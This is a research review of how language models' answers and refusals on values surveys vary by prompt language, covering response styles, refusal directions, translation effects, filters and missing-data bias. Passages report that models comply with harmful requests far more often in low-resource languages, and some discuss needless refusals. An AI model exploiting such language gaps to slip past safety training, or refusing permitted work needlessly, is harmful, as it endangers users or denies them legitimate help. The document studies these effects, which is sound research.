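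The order of the options mattered too. With 120 orders and only eight languages, order can appear informative partly by chance, so the researchers also calculated a measure that adjusts for the number of categories. By that measure, language was more informative than order for all seven models. The answers of Gemma 2 27B without instruction training, which the researchers had screened out, depended mostly on where an option stood in the list, with order accounting for 1.20 of 1.52 bits.

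### Where the neutral option wins

Across the 15 agreement items, neutral was the most common answer in 139 of 840 combinations of model, item and language (17%). Counts of the most common answers are more useful than mutual information for seeing whether a language moves a model from "agree" to "disagree" or only to neutral, because mutual information does not show which answers change.

The four Qwen models account for 122 of the 139. Each model had 120 combinations of item and language, and neutral came first in:

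- 45 for Qwen 2.5 32B
- 32 for Qwen 2.5 72B
- 26 for Qwen 2.5 7B
- 19 for Qwen 2.5 14B
- 10 for Mistral Nemo
- 5 for Llama 3.1 70B
- 2 for Llama 3.1 8B

The results therefore depend heavily on which model a researcher tests. *Mind the Gap* also reports a difference between two of these families. Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "depends", while Llama models largely kept choosing a side.

A single model often chooses the neutral option in some languages but not others. On whether people need a job to develop their talents, Qwen 72B mostly agreed in three languages, was neutral in four and disagreed in one. On whether people who don't work turn lazy, it was neutral in six and disagreed in two. Answers also differed between the two sizes of Qwen. On the duty to have children, Qwen 32B was neutral in seven languages, while Qwen 72B disagreed in seven.

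These counts probably understate how often the models chose the middle. If the researchers merged the scale's options before finding the most common answer, as their description suggests, neutral counted as the most common only when a model chose it more often than "agree" and "agree strongly" combined. A model that chose neutral 35% of the time, "agree" 20% and "agree strongly" 20% would count as agreeing, although neutral was its most common single choice.

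The main gap in the published tables is that they count the languages in which a model was neutral but don't name them. Mistral Nemo was neutral in exactly one language on ten of the 15 items and in none on the other five. The tables don't show whether it was the same language all ten times, or whether Russian draws more neutral answers than English.

The seven models date from 2024, and comparable counts for current models are scarce. Huang and colleagues' results on moral stories suggest that the model still matters more than the language. They removed what the models had in common, then compared each model's pattern of judgements in one language with every other combination of model and language. In 39 of 48 cases, the closest match was the same model in another language, while about five such matches would be expected by chance. When the models answered in free sentences, the number fell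 to 15.

That study's scores exclude replies that took both sides, so they cannot show how often models stay neutral in each language. The study does show that the answer format has a strong effect, since about 15% of free-sentence replies gave no clear judgement, compared with about 1% when the model had to choose a letter.

### Firm answers on sensitive items

Models do not seem to move to the middle on sensitive subjects in general, since the item on same-sex parents drew almost no neutral answers. Six of the seven models agreed with it in all eight languages, including Russian, and Qwen 7B agreed in seven and was neutral in one. In every language, all seven rejected the idea that men have a greater right to a job. The neutral answers were concentrated on work, family duty and exaggerated environmental claims, most of which are less taboo.

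Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may explain this. In their guidelines for that training, developers tell raters to avoid harm to people and the environment, and the models also took firm positions on several environmental items. If this explanation is right, safety training removes neutral answers on some subjects, though it may encourage them on others. The explanation would also fit the 11-language survey by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, in which average scores were often close to neutral but clearly favoured the progressive side on homosexuality and the environment.

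This is plausible but untested. The study gives no counts of the most common answers for models without instruction training, so it cannot show what that training changed. One item also fits the explanation badly. Giving citizens priority over immigrants when jobs are scarce favours one group over another, much as giving priority to men does. Yet Llama 70B agreed with it in seven languages, while Qwen 72B disagreed in seven. Perhaps the training examples treat sex discrimination as a clearer wrong. (The item also names a different nationality in each country's questionnaire, so its content changes with the language.)

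### Do the differences match real populations?

Even if a model's answers vary by language, they may not vary as people's answers do. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o mini and 13 justifiability items shared by the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They asked each item ten times in each language and averaged the ratings. For countries with several languages, they weighted the averages by the share of survey interviews conducted in each language.

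They then measured how far apart each pair of countries was on the items. For countries a and b, with n items and average ratings a_i and b_i, the distance is

d(a,b) = √[(1/n) Σ (a_i − b_i)²]

They compared the distances between countries in the human answers with those in the model's answers. The model's answers varied between languages, but the variation did not clearly follow language families. Western, rich and democratic countries were closer to much of the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Distances within each of the two groups stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language.

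The subject made a large difference:

- **Cheating and bribery:** the model condemned tax fraud, fare dodging, false benefit claims and bribes almost everywhere, more strongly than people do.
- **Personal morality:** its ratings of homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex stayed within the range typical of Western countries.
- **Public order:** it found suicide, prostitution and the death penalty more acceptable than people outside the West do.
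- **Political violence:** people reject it fairly uniformly, but the model's ratings varied more between countries and were often in the middle of the scale.

(The paper contradicts itself on personal morality. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but its discussion implies the opposite, which fits better with a shift towards Western values.)

A model can erase national differences by giving firm answers as well as neutral ones. Its almost universal condemnation of bribery is as uniform as choosing the midpoint every time. Vicario and colleagues average ten replies, so a middling score for political violence could come from consistent 5s and 6s or from a mix of very high and very low scores.

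Some of the convergence also follows from the method. Twelve Latin American countries and territories in the study have Spanish as their only language, and seven countries have only Arabic, so the model's score is the same for every member of each group. English makes up 86% of Kenya's score, so the score is almost certain to resemble Britain's. Kenya's score may well describe what a Kenyan gets when using the model in English, but it is weak evidence that the model fails to distinguish Kenyan culture from British culture, because the prompts never mentioned a country.

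### How people use the middle of the scale

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Survey researchers call a tendency to choose the middle, whatever the question, a middle response style, and a tendency to choose the ends an extreme response style. Harzing, Brown and colleagues (2012) explain in *Response style differences in cross-national research* that both vary between countries and between individuals.

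In a study of 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found that people chose the middle option more often when the questionnaire was in English and the extremes more often when it was in their native language. Those with better English gave fewer middle answers. One explanation is that people hesitate to commit themselves when they are less sure of the nuances. Another is cultural accommodation, the idea that bilingual people adjust their answers to the culture they associate with the language. *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* tested this idea in 14 countries. The multitude hypothesis predicts a similar adjustment in models.

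If a model behaved like Harzing's respondents, it would choose the middle option more often in the languages it handles worst. The tables from Labat and colleagues can't be used to test this because they don't name the languages. The analogy between models and people may also not hold. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises an experiment by Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues on nine models and 2,578 pairs of questions, in which the models generally did not show the response biases that people do.

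A model's share of middle answers in each language should therefore be compared with that of human respondents, rather than expected to be equal across languages. If Turkish respondents choose the middle more often than British ones, a model that chooses it more often in Turkish than in English may be reproducing a real difference, and a model with equal shares in both languages would be more uniform than people are. The language effect that Harzing found should matter less in the World Values Survey, where most people answer in a language they know well, but national differences in response style remain.

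Response styles also affect scores of how closely a model agrees with people. Wightman and colleagues score a model's agreement with a respondent on an item as

1 − |a − m| / R

where a is the person's answer, m is the model's answer and R is the number of options. On a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.8 against someone who answers 2 or 4, and 0.6 against someone who answers 1 or 5. Imagine two countries that are evenly divided on abortion, one between 2s and 4s and the other between 1s and 5s. The model would appear closer to the first country, although it takes neither side in either.

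Wightman and colleagues calculated what a model that always answered neutrally would score and concluded that response styles do not explain their main findings. They add that these styles could matter for two models that tend to answer at the midpoint, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large. (The paper's appendix names Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7.) Of the ten models tested, these two also had the highest overall agreement with people, at 0.746 and 0.717. This may reflect a real similarity to Europeans' views, but a preference for the middle would also help produce this result. In a multilingual survey, a model that chose the middle more often in Czech than in English could appear to match Czech speakers better for that reason alone.

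Researchers therefore need a baseline that includes the share of people who chose the middle option in each language, not just an average. Labat and colleagues used items that people had already answered. They suggest comparing those answers with the models' answers, but leave this to future research.

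## Why refusal differs between languages

Several things could make a model refuse a question in Hindi that it answers in English. Most of its safety training examples may have been in English, and it may have learned different associations from Hindi texts. The Hindi translation may sound more sensitive, or the model may follow instructions less reliably in Hindi. The service that runs the model may also filter Hindi requests differently. These causes can combine, and some have opposite effects on refusal.

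### Each model has its own pattern

Any explanation must account for how refusals vary between models. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 models, 12 American and 12 Chinese, on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. It also included control requests, such as dark fiction, that shift no power but that a cautious assistant might decline. Each of the 768 requests had versions in eight languages.

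Averaged over the models, the refusal rates in the eight languages were within five percentage points of each other for each type of request. Individual models refused clearly more in some languages than in others, and each tended to refuse most in the same languages whatever the type of request. But ranking the languages by one model's refusal rates was almost useless for predicting another model's ranking.

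If the main cause were something that nearly all models share, such as the dominance of English on the internet, the models should rank the languages in roughly the same order. They don't, so much of the variation probably comes from choices that differ between developers. Models from the same country did agree slightly more with each other, which would fit with shared data or habits. (These were requests for help rather than for an opinion, and only AI systems checked the translations.)

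A smaller comparison gives a similar result. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless prompts about equally often in French and German when the prompt did not mention a court, with a gap of at most three percentage points on each of five topics. Mentioning the supreme court affected Apertus differently in French than in German.

### Safety examples mostly in English

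Training adjusts one set of internal numbers that the model uses for every language, so a refusal learned in English can carry over to Slovenian, but this is not guaranteed. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. If this imbalance drives refusals, models should refuse most in English and least in languages with little training text.

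Krasnodębska and her co-authors tested this directly for harmful requests. They took versions of Llama 3.1 that seldom refused and trained them on pairs of replies in which the refusal was the better one. Each round used a different set of languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the larger, 70-billion-parameter model still answered harmfully.

| Languages of the safety examples | Number of examples | English | German | Slovak | Slovenian |
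|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 0.05% | 1.4% | 13.5% | 19.8% |
| Six widely used languages | 17,334 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 11.1% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The training sets also differ in size, so comparing only the first and last rows can't separate the effect of language from the effect of having 12 times as many examples. The middle row helps because that model had six times as many examples, none of them in Slovenian, and still answered 11% of harmful requests in that language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly reports that models that learned safety only from languages with plenty of text did worse than models that also had examples in languages with less.

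Even for harmful requests, though, English is not always where a model is most careful. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared English requests with translated versions in up to 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 gave harmful answers to none of the English originals and to 13.7% of the translated ones, while for Llama 3.3 70B the share fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. (The pipeline also replaced some key terms, so the translated requests were not exact copies.)

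A shortage of safety examples in languages such as Hindi and Farsi should make models more willing to answer value items in those languages, but only some results fit this explanation. It would account for the extra refusals that Piper and Sträter found in English, and for GPT-3.5 answering every item in Hindi. But GPT-4 left almost two-thirds of the items unanswered in Farsi when it had a human persona, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never rated homosexuality in Hindi.

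### A shared direction with blurred boundaries

Researchers can also examine how a model represents a request internally. Each layer encodes the request as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful requests tend to fall in a different region from harmless ones. Researchers call the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one the refusal direction. The further a request lies along it, the more likely the model is to refuse.

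*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computed the refusal direction separately for several languages, including English, German, Chinese and Thai. The directions were nearly parallel, which suggests that a model does not learn refusal from scratch in each language.

The two groups of requests were less clearly separated outside English. On a score where higher means better separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. Gemma 2 9B's scores differed only slightly, at 0.31 in English and 0.28 to 0.29 in German, Thai and Chinese. The researchers consider poor separation a key reason why models answer harmful requests in some languages. However, Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German.

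The refusal direction is also less universal than the earlier paper's title suggests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the analysis on a Qwen model with three more languages. The Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions diverged. The separation score was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.07 in the other two. A shared direction therefore seems to exist mainly among languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably. Ivanova relied on knowledge of related languages to check the Bashkir and Tajik translations, so poor translations may have added to the difference.

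*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) argues that models can still recognize harmful requests in rarer languages but often fail to refuse them. The three models tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of online text, 78.9% in seven with a moderate amount and 43.9% in six with little. Position along the refusal direction still distinguished harmful from harmless requests fairly well in most languages. But harmful requests in the rarest languages were lower along that direction, often too low to trigger a refusal.

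*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which compares English with Indian languages in one model, offers a possible reason. The model detected harm in its middle layers in much the same way in every language, but produced the refusal in later layers through a largely separate process. It could therefore detect harm equally well in two languages and still refuse less often in one of them.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to a question about abortion, because the studies compare clearly harmful requests with clearly harmless ones, and a values question is neither. If it falls near the boundary, poor separation between the two kinds of request could push it to either side, so a model might refuse in one language and answer in another. A weaker harm signal would only make refusals rarer, which again does not fit GPT-4, since it refused more often in Farsi. Aziz and his co-authors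 also put both Farsi and Hindi in the middle group, where the gap was small.

Needless refusals are also harder to measure than harmful answers. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts fluent in 11 languages to check their prompts, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some refusals counted as needless may therefore be justified.

### Different associations in each language

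A model also learns which ideas go together in each language's texts. If the Arabic texts in its training data mentioned homosexuality mostly alongside sin or crime, the model might treat an Arabic question about homosexuality as closer to the subjects it has learned to avoid. Safety training would still cause the refusal, but the difference between languages would come from the texts. If so, a model's answers should differ by language even before safety training, and the differences should depend on the subject.

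Claude 3.5 Sonnet's non-answers depend on the subject. In Arabic, it seldom rated homosexuality but nearly always rated suicide. A general shortage of Arabic safety examples would not produce this difference.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions in English, French and Chinese to see what models learn before later training. They measured bias towards countries rather than refusal. Each model read short scenarios, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and had to choose which side had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. For the main analysis, they kept only the scenarios in which the model usually named opposite sides for the two questions.

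Most of the bias appeared in the chat versions. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral between countries. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored -0.15 on favouring China, where 0 is neutral, and the chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1.

Switching from English to Chinese moved all seven base models towards China, by 0.32 on average. It moved five of the seven chat models the same way, and the average shift across all seven was 0.52. The difference between the two averages was far from statistically significant. So although later training created most of the preference, at least part of the language effect probably came from the texts the base models were trained on. The shifts and the models were small, and an AI model (Claude) translated the scenarios.

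Such associations may matter less between closely related cultures. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* tested 15 chat models on 239 statements from European websites that match voters with parties. Six models answered consistently enough to analyse. Their overall left-right position in English did not differ significantly from their position in German, French, Spanish or Italian. The main difference was that they favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

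### What training in English does to answers in French

The same researchers then trained two of these models, Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on statements from English-language party manifestos. They trained one version of each to prefer left-wing answers and another to prefer right-wing ones. Although all the training examples were in English, the models' opinions shifted in all five languages, mostly without significant differences between languages. This suggests that what developers teach a model about contested subjects in English can affect its answers in other languages, at least Western ones.

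The ability to give a usable answer spread less evenly. An appendix gives the share of replies that clearly agreed or disagreed:

| Prompt language | Before the training | After the training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% | -3.1 |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% | -5.8 |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% | -7.1 |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% | -10.8 |
| French | 98.1% | 86.5% | -11.6 |

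The researchers suggest that the models may have begun to answer in English. A program checked the answers for words of agreement or disagreement. If its French list contained no English words, it would have counted "I agree" as an invalid answer to a French statement, even though the model had only changed language and had not refused for safety reasons. The training also had nothing to do with safety.

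They did not test this, however, and they list three other possibilities: replies without any of the expected words, replies that mixed agreement and disagreement, and more refusals. The two columns also cover different models. The first covers all six consistent ones, and the second covers the four retrained versions of just two. Some of the drop could therefore come from the change of models. (The main text says that the training barely affected the share of valid replies, which is hard to square with the French figure.)

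Other experiments make the explanation more plausible. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model only on English refusals, harmful answers stayed rare in the other languages, but the share of replies in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. They also found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b responded to harmful requests in almost any language with the same one-sentence apology in English. Someone therefore has to read an English reply to a French question to tell whether it is an answer or a refusal.

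Weak command of a language can also produce non-answers without any such training. If this is the cause, models should fail on innocuous questions too, and many of the failures should be off-topic or unreadable. Results from *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test for African languages, fit this pattern. Models often refused its harmless prompts, but the clearer difference between English and the African languages was in off-target or incoherent replies. The gibberish that Llama 3.1 70B produced in Farsi also fits this explanation.

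The results for Swahili may reflect both poor command of the language and weak safety training in it. Martorell and colleagues excluded two models from their language analysis because the models' Swahili was unusable. Among the remaining models, Swahili had the highest refusal rate for requests to gain power at nobody's expense, which models rarely refuse in any language. It had the lowest refusal rate for the control requests, which include subjects that models are supposed to treat with care. Confused replies could explain the high rate, because the judge counted a failure to engage with the request as a refusal. Safety training that carried over poorly to Swahili could explain the low rate.

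### When the translation changes the question

A translation can make an item sound more sensitive even if nobody made a mistake. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, for example, the German version of the casual-sex item specifies frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version specifies sex outside marriage. A single night with a stranger is casual sex in English but does not clearly fit the German description. The Arabic wording would include sex between an unmarried couple who have lived together for ten years, which few English speakers would call casual.

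A model could easily react differently to the three versions. The Arabic one brings in marriage, and with it religion and law, while the German one suggests promiscuity. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn kept the official translations despite such differences. That is the right choice for comparing models with people, but it makes the item a poor test of how language alone affects the answer.

A simple check is to translate the German and Arabic versions back into English and give the model all three English sentences. If it refuses only the one about sex outside marriage, the wording is at least part of the cause. If it answers all three but refuses the Arabic version, the wording is probably not the cause.

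Translation effects should appear in single items rather than across a whole language, and several models should have trouble with the same item. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trouble with the homosexuality item in Hindi meets the first condition but not fully the second, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Qwen model in the same study answered every item in Hindi. The item is a single word, which leaves a translator less room to narrow the question, though the Hindi word may sound harsher or more clinical. Claude did rate the item when prompted in English to answer as an Indian, but that prompt also used the English wording, so the result does not rule out a translation effect. A translation effect also cannot be ruled out for Claude Sonnet 4.6's blanket refusals in Hindi.

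### Filters and company rules

The service's filter, rather than the model, may block a question, and a filter can wrongly flag text in a language it handles badly. If the filter is the cause, unrelated models on the same service should fail to answer the same question, and a model should answer it when run without the filter.

A filter seems to have blocked three models' answers when Nguyen and colleagues asked in Norwegian about genetically modifying humans. The models come from different developers, so they are unlikely to have all learned to avoid that question in Norwegian but not in English. The researchers did not run the models without a filter, which would have settled the matter.

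Company policies can matter too. In the medical test *HealMed*, Gemini 3 Flash never refused in any language, but GPT-4o did. The researchers warn that such differences may reflect providers' policies as well as the models' abilities.

A rule about a country or a leader should produce refusals on a narrow subject. Bard's 71-point gap between Russian and English refusal rates on questions about Putin looks more like the result of a specific rule than of general caution, although refusal rates alone can't prove it. The reason a model gives for refusing, such as the policy of non-interference that Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro cited, is weak evidence of the real one. Qwen, for example, often cited its lack of real-time information when refusing to respond to political statements that didn't require any.

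Developers publish some of their principles. According to documents that Martorell and her co-authors cite, Anthropic's models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's should not erode civic participation. These principles are too general to settle whether a model should rate abortion from 1 to 10. They also can't explain why a model would do so in English but not in Hindi, because they are the same in both languages.

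### What a clean test would compare

To find out how much of a gap comes from safety training, researchers would need the same model before and after that training, and the same items in each language. Let N be the share of non-answers. The part of the gap between Hindi and English that arises with safety training is then

(N after, Hindi − N after, English) − (N before, Hindi − N before, English)

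Suppose a model fails to answer 12% of the items in Hindi and 4% in English before safety training, and 40% and 10% afterwards. The gap grows from 8 to 30 percentage points, so 22 of the 30 points arose with the training. The other 8 must have an earlier cause, such as a poor grasp of Hindi or a confusing translation. (The figures are invented.)

Bladon and Bent come closest to this design, but they compared base models with finished chat models. Between those stages a model learns both to follow instructions and to be safe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training. A better starting point is a model that already follows instructions but hasn't been trained on safety examples. Published base models may also have had some of the later training already, as the behavior of GLM 4's base version suggests.

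The forced-choice format also makes refusals hard to detect. In English, the chat version of Mistral 7B gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%, compared with about 60% in French and Chinese. The low figure does not necessarily mean that the model was refusing more often in English, because the base version, which had no safety training, gave the two answers almost no probability.

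A clean test would therefore collect written replies and have people who know each language separate refusals from replies that are confused or in the wrong language. It would include innocuous questions, such as how important leisure time is, to measure how often the model fails for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. The researchers would run the model themselves, without a provider's filter, and try more than one translation of each question.

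Researchers could train two copies of the model, one with safety examples only in English and the other with the same number spread over several languages. For harmful requests, examples in more languages make refusals more consistent across languages. The effect on value questions is harder to predict, because Hindi examples might teach the model to refuse questions about homosexuality in Hindi too, or that such questions are harmless.

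## How uneven refusal biases a comparison between languages

Leaving out refusals can bias a comparison of a model's opinions in Hindi and English, even though it changes none of the answers the model gave. If the model refuses in Hindi mainly when it would have given a high score, the average of its remaining Hindi answers is too low. A gap between the languages can then appear even if the model's opinions are the same in both.

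### Missing data or an answer?

On one view, a refusal is missing data. The model leans one way or the other and the refusal hides its direction, so the researcher should estimate the hidden score, or at least stop the gap from distorting the average. On the other view, the refusal is the model's response rather than a gap in the data, and a Hindi speaker who gets a refusal has a different experience from an English speaker who gets a score of 9.

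Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, takes the second view. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems on subjects such as abortion and climate change, varying the political identity that the user revealed. The study recorded separately whether the system took a position and which position it took, and counted an answer that took no side as a refusal. On abortion, Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with other users almost never. An average of the positions Claude took would therefore mostly describe its conversations with strongly conservative users, and would miss the more interesting finding that it refused almost everyone else.

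*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which examines how models write about Swedish political issues, uses a single list of six labels. Five describe the strength and direction of the model's stance, and the sixth marks a refusal.

A refusal has no place on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", even when the model picks a listed option called "Refused", which Wang and colleagues distinguish from declining to answer. Treating refusals as answers therefore gives the researcher a second result for each language, the share of refusals, rather than another number to average.

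The missing-data view assumes that there is an answer the model would have given if it hadn't refused. That is reasonable for a person who won't tell an interviewer what they think of abortion, and for a model that rates abortion in seven runs out of ten and refuses in the other three, because the same prompt regularly produces a score. If a model refuses every time, there may be no answer until a stricter prompt forces one, and that answer may depend on how the prompt forces it. The missing-data view therefore works best when refusals are occasional, and the refusal rate becomes the main result when they are nearly universal.

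### Three kinds of missing answers

Statisticians classify missing answers by what the gaps depend on.

| Kind | What the gaps depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing that matters for the survey | The connection fails in 5% of requests |
| Missing at random | Only things the researcher has recorded | The model refuses more in Hindi, but its Hindi refusals are unrelated to the score it would have given |
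| Missing not at random | The answer itself, even after accounting for everything recorded | In Hindi, the model refuses mostly when it would have given a 9 |

("Missing at random" is a confusing name, since the gaps in that case do follow a pattern. The pattern is just one that the researcher can account for.)

If answers are missing completely at random, the average of the remaining answers is off only by chance. If the chance that an answer is missing depends only on the language and the item, the average for each item in each language is still unbiased, but an average over several items may not be. If that chance depends on what the answer would have been, even the average for one item in one language is biased.

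Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, judged the missing answers in their data to be completely random. They had five models each invent 1,000 students and fill in a 44-item questionnaire about learning for every student. The share of students with at least one missing answer ranged from 13.9% (GPT-4o) to 35.4% (Llama 3.1 8B). With most models, the output stopped partway through a student's answers and resumed with the next batch of ten students. GPT-4o left no answers missing on the first item and 137 on the last.

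That judgement is sensible for a technical fault and a harmless subject, but it is not strictly correct, because the items always came in the same order and so the gaps did depend on the item. The last 22 items all concern study strategies and self-regulation, so an average over all the answers would give those subjects too little weight. Vogelsmeier and colleagues avoided this in their main analyses by using only complete questionnaires. The same fault could do more damage in a multilingual survey. If Hindi text reached the length limit sooner, the Hindi data would be missing more of the later items than the English data.

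Refusals are usually less evenly spread. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four experiments on political opinion with ten models. Only three models gave enough answers in all four. Where many answers were missing, they mostly clustered in particular versions of the prompt. In an experiment about an energy law, for example, three models' failure rates depended on whether the prompt encouraged accuracy, party loyalty or neither.

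Some of these gaps may not be refusals either. Four of the five models that reason before answering gave too few answers in at least two experiments. In early tests, such models had often failed to answer within the 1,000-token limit. Pate and colleagues doubled the limit for them, but that may not always have been enough.

Clustering of this kind shows that the scores aren't missing completely at random, but it doesn't show that whether a score is missing depends on what it would have been. The data alone can't settle that, because testing it would require the missing scores. The best evidence comes from refusals that reveal an opinion, which a bare "I can't help with that" does not. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku defended homosexuality in Dutch instead of rating it, the score it would have given was surely near 10.

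### The size of the bias

Let Y be the score that the model would give in a particular run, and let R be 1 if it answers and 0 if it refuses. If there are no other non-answers, P(R=1) is the valid reply rate. The mean of the answers given is

E(Y | R=1) = E(YR) / P(R=1)

because YR is zero whenever the model refuses. The covariance of Y and R measures whether high scores tend to go with answering (positive) or with refusing (negative):

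Cov(Y,R) = E(YR) − E(Y) × P(R=1)

Dividing this by P(R=1) gives the difference between the mean of the answers given and the mean of all the answers the model would have given:

E(Y | R=1) − E(Y) = Cov(Y,R) / P(R=1)

The bias in a language is the observed mean score minus the mean the model would have if it never refused. It is zero if refusals are unrelated to the score, however many there are. If the model refuses mostly when its score would be high, the covariance between answering and the score is negative and the observed mean is too low. The observed gap between two languages is the true gap plus the bias in the first language minus the bias in the second.

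Suppose that a model would rate an item at 9 in half its runs and at 5 in the other half, in both language A and language B. The true mean is 7.0 in both. In A it always answers, but in B it refuses 60% of the runs that would have been a 9. Out of 100 runs in B, the researcher gets twenty 9s, fifty 5s and 30 refusals. The mean of the answers given is

(20 × 9 + 50 × 5) / 70 = 6.14

The formula gives the same result. E(YR) is 4.3, so the covariance is 4.3 − 7.0 × 0.7 = −0.6, and the bias is −0.6 / 0.7 = −0.86. The model appears to be almost a point less approving in B, although its opinions are the same in both languages.

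In each row of the next table, the model refuses a different set of runs in B, but the true mean is always 7.0. The last column shows the lowest possible mean, with every refusal scored as 1, and the highest, with every refusal scored as 10.

| Runs refused in B | Valid reply rate | Mean of answers given | Refusals scored 5.5 | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of all runs, at random | 70% | 7.00 | 6.55 | 5.2 to 7.9 |
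| 60% of the 9s | 70% | 6.14 | 5.95 | 4.6 to 7.3 |
| 60% of the 5s | 70% | 7.86 | 7.15 | 5.8 to 8.5 |

Equal valid reply rates in two languages don't guarantee a fair comparison. The rate is 70% throughout, but if in one language the model refused where it would have answered 9, and in the other where it would have answered 5, the average scores would differ by 1.7 points.

How much a model's answers vary also limits the bias. The bias can't exceed the standard deviation of Y multiplied by √[(1 − p)/p], where p is the valid reply rate. In the example, the standard deviation is 2, so the bias is at most 1.3 points. If a model would give the same score to an item in every run, refusals can't bias the mean for that item. Models often do repeat their answers. In *GYROval*, with randomness at its lowest setting, the 20 models gave the same answer to an item in 91.7% to 100% of runs.

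Bias can be larger when an index averages different items. In the 11-language survey by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, models rated homosexuality 8.7 on average and abortion 5.6. A model with exactly those opinions in two languages would score 7.15 on an index averaging the two items if it answered both. If it refused the homosexuality item in one language, its score there would be 5.6, and it would look much more conservative than in the other language.

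Averages over several models have the same weakness. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of predictions about the 2024 American presidential election, reports that Claude 3 Haiku refused questions about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump. It warns that the models that answer may not be typical of the rest. Likewise, GPT-4 has much less weight in a ten-model average for Farsi, where it seldom answered, than in one for Japanese.

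### Dropping items and filling gaps

The simplest remedy is to drop an item in every language if the model often refuses it in one of them. All languages then share the same items, but the dropped items tend to be the most contested. The questions Wightman and colleagues dropped included one on where people stand between left and right, which is a serious loss for a survey of political values, and one on how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. These were the two questions that people skipped most often (14.9% and 13.2%).

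Midpoint imputation keeps the item by scoring each refusal as the middle of the scale. If m is the midpoint and p is the valid reply rate, the error in the mean is

(1 − p) × [m − E(Y | R=0)]

where E(Y | R=0) is the average score the model would have given in the runs it refused. The method is right only if that average happens to equal the midpoint. In the example, the refused answers were all 9s, so the error is 0.3 × (5.5 − 9) = −1.05. This is worse than leaving the refusals out. Midpoint imputation even creates a gap when refusals are completely random, as the first row of the table shows. It does better when the refused answers would have been near the middle, as with the 5s in the last row.

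Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, used this method on a 24-item questionnaire by Geert Hofstede with five options per item. They scored every unrecognisable reply as 3. They also assigned a 3 in every language to two items about the respondent's own health. This can make languages look slightly more alike, but it can't create a gap between them.

When the prompts and replies were in Chinese, about 7% of the replies from Llama 2 7B and 24% of those from Llama 2 13B were unrecognisable. At least 99% of the other models' replies were usable. If 24% of replies were set to 3, an item that the model otherwise rated 5 would average about 4.5, and Chinese would seem to make the model more moderate. Zhong and colleagues instead told the two Llama models to reply in English to the Chinese prompts. That probably saved many answers, but for these models only the language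 of the question changes, while for the others the language of the reply changes too.

Another option is to fill each gap with the most common answer to the item, as *GYROval* does in a check on its results. In the worked example, this would replace the missing 9s with 5s and lower the mean to 5.8, the worst estimate so far.

The method did little harm in *GYROval* itself, because only about 2% of replies were missing in English and in Russian, and most of those were blank or unreadable rather than refusals. Filling in the missing replies changed the agreement between model rankings, measured from 0 to 1, by at most 0.005. But rankings can stay the same when scores change, so the missing replies could still matter for the difference between languages. The average shift between English and Russian was only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2% of missing replies could move a score by almost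 0.02 if they all went the same way.

### Comparing only the items answered in both languages

Matching is more flexible than dropping an item from every language. For each pair of languages, the researcher uses only the items that the model answered in both. In the two-item index example, this would remove the homosexuality item from both languages' scores and correctly show no difference.

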